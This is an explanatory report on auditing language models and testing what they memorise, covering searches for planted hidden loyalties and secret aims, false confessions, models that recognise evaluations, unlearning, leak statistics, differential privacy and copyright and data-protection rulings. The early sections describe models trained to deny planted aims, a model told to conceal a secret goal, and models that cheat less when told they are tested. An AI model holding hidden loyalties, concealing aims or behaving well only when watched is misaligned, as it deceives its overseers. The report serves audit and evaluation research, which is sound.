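Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box methods, including direct questions and prefilling, and varied how much the auditor knew. The table gives the share of answers that revealed the loyalty. Each combination of method and model had 30 answers, too few to rule out a low rate of disclosure.

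| What the auditor knew | Answers revealing the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of user that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the kind of user | 0–17% |

Knowing the kind of user didn't help, presumably because the models had learned to refuse such users when they supported any other politician. Petri, which can simulate whole conversations, also failed to activate the loyalty without knowing who the politician was.

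When Lamerton and Roger told Petri both conditions, the small, medium and large models gave loyal answers in 8, 10 and 8 of 20 conversations. These results need a negative control before they can count as a successful detection. The original small model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20. Small models may go along with an extreme user whichever politician the user supports, so an auditor without this control could have wrongly concluded that a model had a planted loyalty.

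A better test is to change the politician and keep everything else the same. With both conditions known, the five methods revealed the loyalty in 18% of the medium model's answers when the prompts named the right politician, and in between 4% and 8% when they named any of four others. An auditor who doesn't know the politician could repeat this comparison for every plausible politician, but testing 100 politicians with 50 kinds of user, at 20 conversations each, would take 100,000 conversations.

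The audits might have worked better on a more robust loyalty, since even when Petri was fully informed, its conversations activated this one only about half the time. Checking the training data was more promising. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations that another language model rated most concerning were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three rated most concerning was. These counts are very small, and an outside auditor usually can't see the training data.

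### Confessions from innocent models

A leading question can make a model confess to an aim it doesn't have. In Lamerton and Roger's study, a language model flagged 106 answers as revealing the tested model's loyalty to a politician, but the researchers rejected 35 after reading them. They counted a confession only if it named the politician, the kind of user and the behaviour. White-box methods can also produce false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the auditor after false leads.

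Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, measured false confessions by questioning the original Llama 3.3 70B about the behaviours in AuditBench. When they pressed it to name a hidden goal, 9% of its answers matched the behaviour of making users emotionally attached, and 6.5% matched self-promotion. Both are easy guesses for a chatbot that has to name a hidden motive, so a detailed confession to something unusual is stronger evidence than a generic one.

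They made this measurement while testing a new way to get confessions. They trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate a planted model's answers to ordinary chat questions, then questioned the copy. The copy may pick up the behaviour more readily than the habit of denying it. With the most insistent prompt, the copies confessed in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for the planted models. The comparison favours the copies somewhat, because their figure is the highest rate reached at any point in training.

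As a control, Prasanna and colleagues repeated the procedure with a model that had no planted behaviour. The resulting copy falsely confessed to each of 12 behaviours in at most 1.5% of its answers, and to the other two in 16.5%. Copies of the models that had those two behaviours confessed to them in 100% and 97% of answers. Imitation therefore transferred real information about the planted behaviours. Most of the improvement disappeared when the imitator was a much smaller Llama model, possibly because it didn't share the original model's starting weights.

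### Training a model to report its aims

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer questions about itself more honestly. They used 770 short examples in which the model answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully states whether its answer was correct. None of the examples involved hidden aims.

They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second aim in the system prompt. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors and secretly use a single expensive airline. The prompt also ordered it to keep this aim confidential. Afterwards, they asked whether it had a hidden objective, and scored the answers with

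F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of true confessions, FP false confessions and FN false denials. The ordinary GPT-4.1 never confessed and scored 0. The trained version scored 0.98, with false confessions in 0% to 1% of the runs that had no secret aim. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the aim's details, depending on the task.

The researchers also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it admitted having a second aim. The cover story made no difference to the trained model in three of four tasks. Prefilling was less reliable. It recovered every detail from Claude Sonnet 4 when there was no cover story, but when there was one, Claude mentioned the story in at least 97% of the interrogations.

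These tests resemble the recovery of a system prompt, because the aim was in the model's context, not its weights. The training also reduced how often the model followed a system instruction that conflicted with a user's request, from 72% to 61%. The model may therefore have confessed in some cases because it failed to follow the instruction to keep quiet, though Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that this is the main cause. They also warn that a model might pursue an aim learned in training without being able to describe it.

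### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume a model behaves much the same in a test as in ordinary use. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that current models can often tell the two apart. They showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real conversations, and asked which were which. The models ranked a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best. The study did not measure how often models recognise tests unprompted or whether doing so changes their behaviour.

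In November 2026, OpenAI researchers published a study of how often six models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models did so in 57.0% to 83.7% of runs in a test of whether the model respects warnings, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding tool.

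However, the models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. Their results seemed to depend heavily on what purpose they inferred for the test. They followed the warnings in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly identified its purpose, but in only 22.8% of those where they took it for a check on whether they would resist malicious instructions. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse as well as better. The researchers caution that the tests only roughly matched the real cases.

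Counting written mentions can also miss cases where a model recognises a test. Anthropic acknowledges that its Mythos 5 model does not always mention that it is aware of being tested. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used a white-box method to look for signs that this awareness had influenced the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it improved.

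To measure whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested, researchers can run the same task with and without a sentence that tells the model it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, which it calls very tentative, using a programming task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding the sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. A small change does not prove that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, because the model may have recognised the test without being told.

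### Planted aims and real ones

Planted aims are probably easier to find than aims that arise during a model's main training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that brief training on a single behaviour can leave a small, readable trace in a model's internal activity, whereas a naturally acquired aim may be more spread out. Models with planted aims also deny them only out of learned habit. Prasanna and colleagues write that no existing test model reliably uses strategy to evade audits, for example by working out when it is being tested and behaving well only then.

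Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess because many of the models readily admitted their planted behaviour when asked. A real aim that arose by accident might come without this training, which could make it easier to find. But a model that can't describe its own aim would also deny having one, without intending to deceive.

Researchers can therefore use planted aims to compare methods and expose their weaknesses. If a method misses a planted aim, its failure to find one in a commercial model is weak evidence that the model has none. Success is harder to generalise from, because even within AuditBench it depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models.

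## Checking that information has been removed, and what a clean result is worth

Testers usually probe a model because they suspect a leak or a hidden aim. They may also probe it after unlearning, which is changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or outputs certain information. In that case, the developer hopes they find nothing.

### Why developers try unlearning

A person may ask a company to delete their data, or a publisher may object that a model reproduces its books. Developers may also want a model to lack dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. They could remove the material from the training data and retrain the model, but doing this for every request is too expensive.

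Unlearning methods adjust the weights of the finished model instead. They use a forget set, which contains the unwanted material, and a retain set of things the model should still know. Further training then minimises

L(forget) + λ L(retain)

where L(forget) is high if the model still produces the unwanted material, L(retain) is high if it does badly on the rest, and λ sets the balance between them. A method called GradDiff directly lowers the probability of the texts in the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats them as answers to avoid. RMU changes the internal activity that the unwanted subject produces.

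Unlearning that makes one wording less likely can leave others available. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports that methods based on NPO shift probability towards text with a related meaning, so the forgetting is often superficial. *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) points out that a model can give the same information in other words. A tester who only compares the model's output with the original text would miss this.

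### The model that was meant to forget Harry Potter

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich trained a version of Llama 2 to forget Harry Potter, using text with the books' distinctive names and terms replaced by generic content. They had GPT-4 rate the model's continuations for apparent familiarity with the Harry Potter world, and these scored 77% lower than the original model's.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the same model in other ways. The results changed most when they asked trivia questions instead of requesting continuations. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on questions with short answers, and only a little worse on questions with two options. The model had probably forgotten less than its familiarity score suggested, because the score depends on terms from the books, which the model had been trained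 to avoid.

Giving the unlearned model a summary or the first few lines of the first book raised its familiarity score. Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian did not bring the knowledge back. Both models scored much lower in these languages than in English, and the unlearned model still scored lower than the original. But Llama 2 was weak in both languages, so this is limited evidence that the forgetting carried over.

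Lynch and colleagues had no comparison model trained without text about Harry Potter. Such a model would get about half the two-option questions right by guessing, and could pick up names from a summary. Even so, the similar trivia scores of the two models are good evidence that much of the knowledge remained.

Later work found other ways to recover unlearned answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that adding unrelated text before the question can bring them back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a white-box experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had supposedly lost dangerous biological knowledge. They altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights, which raised its accuracy on the relevant questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. The model must therefore still have contained the knowledge.

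*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes trying a varied set of methods for getting around the unlearning and scoring the model by the one that recovers the most information, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

### Asking the same question many times

A model can also pass when asked once and fail when asked repeatedly. Many unlearning tests miss this because they use greedy decoding.

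*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) repeatedly sampled answers from the Harry Potter model and counted any answer containing the right keyword as a leak. Greedy decoding suggested the model had forgotten everything it was asked about. With sampling, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions. An upper bound is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the sample, so the actual rates may be lower. The experiment also had no control model to show how often a keyword would turn up by chance.

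*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) did include a control. One of its tests uses TOFU, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The models had to forget 20 of the authors and remember the other 180. The control was a model trained without the questions and answers about those 20.

They sampled 200 answers to each question, and another program judged whether each answer implied the true one. If c of the n answers are correct, the estimated chance of at least one correct answer among k is

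1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Averaging over the questions gives the score they call leak@k. The table shows it for a small Llama 3.2 model, with answers drawn from the model's full range of probabilities.

| Model | One answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Control, trained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |
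| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.602 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. That conclusion is too strong, because the control, a model never trained on the 20 authors, still answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. GradDiff scored 0.835 and NPO scored 0.745, which suggests that both left some information behind, but LoUK and BLUR-NPO leaked no more than the control did by guessing.

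Their test on news articles includes an example of such a guess. When asked which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus route, GradDiff, NPO and BLUR-NPO all produced the correct answer, 669, within 64 attempts, but so did a model trained without the article. The old number hints at the new one, and 64 attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly.

### When a score is too good

Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, RULE, samples answers from the model during unlearning, picks out those that match the truth and trains the model against them. Its score is 0.041, far below the control's 0.622, and they present this difference as a success.

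A model that almost never gives the correct answer is a good result for someone who wants it never to state a fact. But a model with no information about the authors it is asked about would sometimes guess correctly, so a model that almost never does has probably learned which answers to avoid. If a question has only a few plausible answers, a user might be able to identify the true one because the model leaves it out. Reisizadeh and colleagues don't test this.

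A model can also produce a clean result because unlearning has damaged it. In a four-option multiple-choice test of dangerous biological knowledge, a model treated with the unlearning method NPO answered 26% of questions correctly, about the same as guessing. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added "Sorry, I don't know the answer" as a fifth option, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. It wrote gibberish when asked to answer in its own words. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) recommends testing free-form answers as well as multiple choice, partly because multiple choice can hide this kind of damage.

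The harm may be limited to related subjects. Lynch and colleagues found that the model trained to forget Harry Potter had also lost some familiarity with English mythology and the making of the films.

### What zero leaks prove

Suppose a tester tries n independent prompts and none produces a leak. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

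p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Scholten and colleagues' bound for yes-or-no leaks gives the same value when the sample contains no leaks.

With 5,000 clean prompts, the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. The result is therefore compatible with up to 600 leaks in a million uses. The true number could be zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the bound to one leak in a million would take about three million clean prompts.

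The calculation requires independent prompts. If a tester asks 100 questions 50 times each, the 5,000 clean answers don't justify a 0.06% bound on the leak rate for other questions. The test covered only 100 different questions, so 3% of all similar questions could still leak every time.

The tester must also recognise leaks. If the check catches only half of them, perhaps because it misses paraphrases, the bound doubles to 0.12%.

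Above all, the test prompts must resemble the prompts that the model will receive in use. A sample of ordinary customer questions is weak evidence of what journalists or children will ask. Even with representative prompts, the bound can fail if the model detects the test and behaves differently.

Random testing can miss leaks that a determined searcher would find, because the searcher doesn't choose prompts at random. Suppose ten prompts in a million always produce a leak. A random sample of 5,000 prompts has a 95% chance of missing all ten, and ordinary users will rarely come across them. The searcher needs to find only one, and can use each answer to choose the next prompt. Someone who already has the text that precedes a secret can also use that text as the prompt.

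### Forecasting rare outputs

A test can get more information from the same prompts by measuring how likely each one was to produce the unwanted output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast how a model will behave on many more prompts. They studied harmful answers and actions, but the same calculation could apply to privacy leaks.

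For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces the unwanted output. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so they convert each one to

ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. The line relates ψ to the logarithm of how many prompts it takes, on average, to find one that bad. Extending it gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a leak, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then have about a 1.7% chance of producing a leak, although a tester who took one answer to each of the first 1,000 would almost certainly have seen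 none.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the probabilities.

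An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten has a large error for a privacy guarantee, but it is more informative than a count of zero. The method requires access to token probabilities or extensive repeated sampling. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their prompts in response to the model's answers.

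### Planting a secret before training

Developers can also test for memorisation with a secret of their own. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a four-step method.

1. The developer chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and fills in the digits at random.
2. The developer adds this sentence to the training data once or several times.
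3. After training, a program calculates how probable the model makes the planted sentence and the alternatives that the developer could have planted.
4. The program ranks them by probability and calculates the planted sentence's exposure.

The formula is

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank)

There are 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers. If the planted one ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 20 bits. A number the model has not memorised typically ranks near the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

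Choosing the planted number at random removes the main difficulty in testing for contact details, because nothing in the prompt hints at the right digits. The unused numbers serve as the negative control. In one experiment, the planted number ranked first among the billion possible numbers, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit.

Greedy decoding would have missed it. The model's most likely first digit was 0, while the planted number began with 2, so a tester who asked for the number would have received a wrong one. A more careful search, which explored the most probable partial numbers first, found such a number after about 100,000 queries. In repeated experiments with numbers of this length, the search always succeeded when estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates can exceed 30 because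 they come from a fitted curve.)

A longer secret needs a higher exposure before anyone can extract it. Carlini and colleagues also trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees and measured the exposure of ten real secrets. They extracted a social security number with an exposure of 32, but not a credit card number with an exposure of 36, because there are far more possible card numbers.

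Google used the method on Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in an email and was trained on the messages of millions of users. The team planted each random phrase between one and 10,000 times among about a billion word sequences. The rarest phrases had negligible exposure. Phrases planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, meaning they were about 1,000 times as likely as a random alternative but still very unlikely to appear.

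*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to codes planted in fine-tuning data. It uses exposure to detect slight memorisation that doesn't show up in the model's answers.

Only someone who controls the training data can plant a secret, so outsiders can't use this test on a finished commercial model. The result also depends on how well the planted strings represent the real secrets. A number planted once may have low exposure even if the model has memorized a phone number that occurs in 200 email signatures.

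### Limiting what training can learn from one record

Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record during training, so the protection doesn't depend on which prompts a tester tries. If D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in one record, A is the training procedure and S is any set of possible outcomes, then

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding a record to the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small extra amount δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. To achieve this, the training software caps the effect of each record on every update to the weights, then adds enough random noise to hide what any one record contributed.

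Carlini and colleagues tested differentially private training on the small model in which they had planted a number. Exposure fell from 31.0 to between 1.1 and 3.6. At the strongest setting, with ε = 0.65, the model's average prediction error was 44% higher than without the protection. Exposure also stayed low when they added so little noise that ε was a billion, which gives no useful guarantee. Low measured exposure therefore doesn't prove that the privacy guarantee is strong.

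*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion weights that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. Applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning would not have protected anything the model had memorised earlier. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The planted number helps to show what these values mean. If the number isn't in the training data, it has a one in a billion chance of ranking first. If one record contains it, the guarantee allows a chance of at most

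e² × 10⁻⁹ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁹

or about 7.5 in a billion. This holds for every way of searching the model, including methods that nobody has invented yet, provided that Google implemented the training correctly.

VaultGemma's guarantee treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a record, rather than each person or fact. If a phone number occurs in k sequences, the multiplier grows from e² to e^(2k). For ten sequences, that is about 485 million, which gives a nine-digit number effectively no protection. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. The guarantee is therefore weakest for frequently repeated details, which ordinary models are also most likely to leak.

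Google also ran the known-opening test on about a million training sequences, using openings and endings of 50 tokens each. Google found no memorised text in VaultGemma, even when it allowed 10% of an ending to differ. Every earlier Gemma model without the protection had reproduced some. The 3/n rule therefore puts VaultGemma's rate of reproducing memorised text below about three in a million for this kind of sequence and prompt.

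The protection considerably reduces quality. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an unprotected Google model of similar size, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. The last row, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), gives average FactScore, which measures how much of a model's writing is factually correct.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
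|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy on AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Some of the gap may have other causes, because VaultGemma uses the training data and methods of the older Gemma 2. Google describes VaultGemma as roughly equal to unprotected models from five years earlier.

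A developer has to choose differential privacy before training, so it can't help with a deletion request for a model that already exists. It also covers only the training data, not documents in the model's context.

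## Prompt outputs as evidence before courts and regulators

Prompt tests have also become evidence in copyright and data protection disputes. A songwriter may use one to prove that a model stores a song. The judge may also need to know whether ordinary users can extract the song, and whether the company or the user is responsible when they do. One test rarely settles all three questions. If a 300-word passage from a novel appears once in 50,000 attempts, the model has almost certainly memorised it, but hardly any users will ever see it.

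### Nine songs in Munich

The most detailed ruling on such a test is GEMA v OpenAI, which the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) decided on 11 November 2025 (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*). GEMA, which manages music rights for songwriters and publishers in Germany, sued over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken".

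GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT short questions that gave a song's title and requested the words, the author or the chorus, and then the first and second verses. They put some of these questions to GPT-4 and others to customised versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-4o. For the customised versions, they switched off web search so that the lyrics could not have come from a web page retrieved at the time. They also gave these versions an instruction describing the chatbot as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full.

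The answers mixed real lyrics with invented ones. For "36 Grad", ChatGPT gave the 25-word chorus exactly and then made up a first verse. For "Männer", it got the first four lines right, 15 words in all. It reproduced five of the other songs so extensively that the court had no doubt they were recognisable.

The court concluded that the models had memorised all nine lyrics. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on these songs, so the court had information that researchers usually lack when they test commercial models. The court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. That reasoning is convincing for the songs that ChatGPT reproduced at length, but the 15 words from "Männer" are well short of the 37 or so that researchers normally require. Memorisation is still by far the most likely explanation for "Männer", because the song was in the training data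 and the question included only its title.

The court didn't ask for a negative control, which would have made the finding stronger. GEMA's lawyers could have asked the same questions about songs released after the models' training ended. A chatbot told that it knows every lyric would probably have invented some, and the lawyers could have counted how often four invented lines matched the real ones.

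### OpenAI's riddle

OpenAI objected that GEMA's lawyers had provoked the answers by trying their prompts several times and by telling the chatbot it was an expert on lyrics. To show that users can make a model produce almost anything, OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 tasks whose one-word answers together formed lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". One task was to multiply six by six, and another asked for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team (Neuer, also a German word for "new").

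The riddle contains a cue for every word, so a model that had never seen either song could solve it. The court thought the example supported GEMA, because GEMA's simple questions were very different from the riddle. GEMA had also submitted other outputs for all nine songs, including some from prompts that asked for guitar chords.

The court made its finding without stating how many attempts the lawyers had needed. This omission hardly affects the proof of memorisation for the long lyrics, because a few extra tries will not produce a whole song by chance. The number of attempts would matter a good deal for estimating how often ordinary users receive the lyrics.

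### When a memorised text is a copy

Under German copyright law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that can make it directly or indirectly perceptible to the human senses. OpenAI argued that its models contain no identifiable record of the lyrics. It said that the weights reflect patterns from the whole training set, and that a particular sequence of words has a probability only once a user enters a prompt.

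LG München I held that the law does not require a separate record. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards part of the sound but still counts as a copy of the music. The court left open exactly how memorisation works, because simple prompts had been enough to make the model output the lyrics.

It added that a copy can exist even if retrieving it takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. By this reasoning, a passage stored in the model could arguably infringe copyright even if extracting it would take a user 10²⁰ attempts and no user would ever see it.

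German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts for information. The court accepted that this exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data. The exception does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because they serve no further analysis.

### Who produces the output?

OpenAI also argued that the user makes the copy, because the user's prompt determines the output. The court disagreed because OpenAI had selected the training data and designed and trained the models, and GEMA's questions were too open to determine the content of the answers. According to the editors' summary of the ruling, responsibility can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not when the prompts are simple.

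Ahmed and colleagues note that how easily a text can be reproduced is important in copyright cases, and they needed thousands of attempts to get GPT-4.1 past its first refusal. Their method can show that a model has memorised a book, but it is weaker evidence that the company is responsible when such text appears.

The court also relied on earlier research to find that OpenAI had been at least negligent. It reasoned that the company had known about memorisation since 2021, when Carlini and colleagues published the GPT-2 extractions that OpenAI had helped them confirm.

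The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, to disclose how much it had used them and what it had earned, and to pay damages. It dismissed a claim that attributing garbled lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights. OpenAI had told the court that current methods cannot make a model unlearn a particular text. The court still refused a six-month grace period, partly because a year had passed since GEMA's warning letter and OpenAI estimated that training a new model takes six months.

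OpenAI has appealed the ruling, arguing that the court misunderstood how models work, as Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April. The law firm Hogan Lovells' case tracker, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Prompts that contain part of the work

On 31 July 2026, the same chamber ruled mostly in GEMA's favour against Suno, a company whose model generates music. The German software company DATEV published a summary of the decision. GEMA had entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, and complained that the resulting music copied the original music. Suno replied that the user was responsible because GEMA had refined its prompts over many rounds, and that such detailed prompts narrow the range of possible outputs.

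GEMA's prompts contained the lyrics, so they could not have proved that the model had memorised them. But the claim did not concern the lyrics, and the prompts specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Lyrics suggest a rhythm, since their stresses have to fit the music, but they indicate much less about the tune. New lyrics in the same metre could serve as a control. If the model produced the famous melody only with the original words, the metre alone could not explain it.

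On 28 May 2026, another chamber in Munich held a search engine company directly liable for false statements about businesses in its AI-generated overviews (LG München I, 2026). It treated the overviews as the company's own content, not as mere search results.

### Getty Images and the English meaning of a copy

A week before the ruling on song lyrics, the High Court of England and Wales reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, claimed that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had unlawfully imported it into the United Kingdom. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy, but she held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not one.

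The two courts judged different evidence. In Munich, GEMA argued that the models contained the lyrics and submitted outputs to prove it. In London, Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy because making it had involved copying, but did not claim that the weights stored its photographs. The English ruling therefore doesn't settle what would happen if a claimant showed that a model could reproduce a particular photograph almost exactly.

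Getty had also complained about outputs, but it dropped that claim during the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question. It dropped its claim about training too, for lack of evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

### How the New York Times got its examples

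When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. The newspaper had used a known-opening test, prompting the model with the start of each article.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products. OpenAI said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results, had used deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use, and had included in them parts of the articles it was trying to extract. It added that normal people do not use ChatGPT this way.

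These objections concern how often ordinary users would see such text. They do little to show that GPT-4 had not memorised the articles, because a matching continuation of several hundred words would not occur by coincidence, even in 50,000 attempts. An ordinary user could also supply an article's opening, since some paywalls show the first paragraphs for free.

In April 2025, the judge allowed the main copyright claims to go ahead. In January 2026, he upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Such conversations are much better evidence of ordinary use than any set of test prompts. If a search that recognised every copy found no copied articles in a random sample of that size, the 3/n rule would put the rate of copying below about one in 6.7 million conversations.

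### Fifty words in Kadrey v Meta

Extraction tests helped Meta in Kadrey v Meta, a lawsuit by a group of authors over the training of its Llama models. Even with prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data, experts could get no more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria found that Llama could not produce enough of the books to matter, and ruled that Meta's training on them was fair use, an exception to copyright in American law.

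An output of that length can be good evidence of memorisation even if it is useless to someone who wants to read the book for free. Cooper warns against confusing memorisation with market substitution, where people use a copy instead of buying the original. Judge Chhabria also thought that a flood of competing AI-written books might harm authors, but the authors who sued had not presented enough evidence of it. An extraction test would not measure this harm, because the competing books need not copy anything.

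The decision depended on the evidence about these books. When Ahmed and colleagues wrote, Kadrey and Bartz v Anthropic were the only two American cases to have reached a ruling on fair use. They point out that the claimants in both cases presented no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their works. A claimant who can show that a model outputs long extracts from the book in dispute would therefore bring a different case. Long extracts from Harry Potter would not help a claimant suing over another book, because models memorise some books far more thoroughly than others.

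### When a model counts as anonymous

Data protection lawyers and regulators have a similar dispute over whether a model contains personal data. If it doesn't, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the model itself, but it still applies to training on personal data and to personal data in outputs.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 in December 2024. The Board considers a model trained on personal data to be anonymous only if the likelihood is "insignificant" both that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model and that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

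The Board expects developers to document how well their models resist known attacks. It names membership inference, attribute inference (working out an undisclosed trait of someone in the training data), exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction attacks. Inversion and reconstruction attacks use a model's behaviour to work out its training data.

This standard is more demanding than a test with simple questions. If a determined attacker might reasonably type a prompt that causes a leak, a developer can't dismiss the leak just because an ordinary customer never would. But the Board doesn't say what number counts as insignificant. A test that finds no leaks only sets an upper limit on the leak rate, and the same limit might satisfy one regulator and not another.

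Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a very different position in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and turns them into mathematical relationships that no longer refer to an individual. In its view, people can demand access, correction or deletion for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model. It also argued that a match between an output and the training data doesn't prove the model stored the information, since the model might have produced it by coincidence.

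Coincidence probably explains most of the email addresses that mGPT completed, but it can't explain the full set of one person's contact details that GPT-2 reproduced. Splitting text into tokens evidently doesn't prevent a model from reproducing it. The Munich court rejected a similar argument about song lyrics, although copyright and data protection law involve different legal questions.

### Keeping a record that a court can use

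These disputes would be easier to resolve if testers recorded more than the successful outputs. A complete record of the prompts includes any system prompt, custom instructions and settings as well as the user's questions. In the GEMA case, one of OpenAI's main objections was to the instruction to act as an expert on lyrics, and the court could assess that objection only because it knew the instruction's wording.

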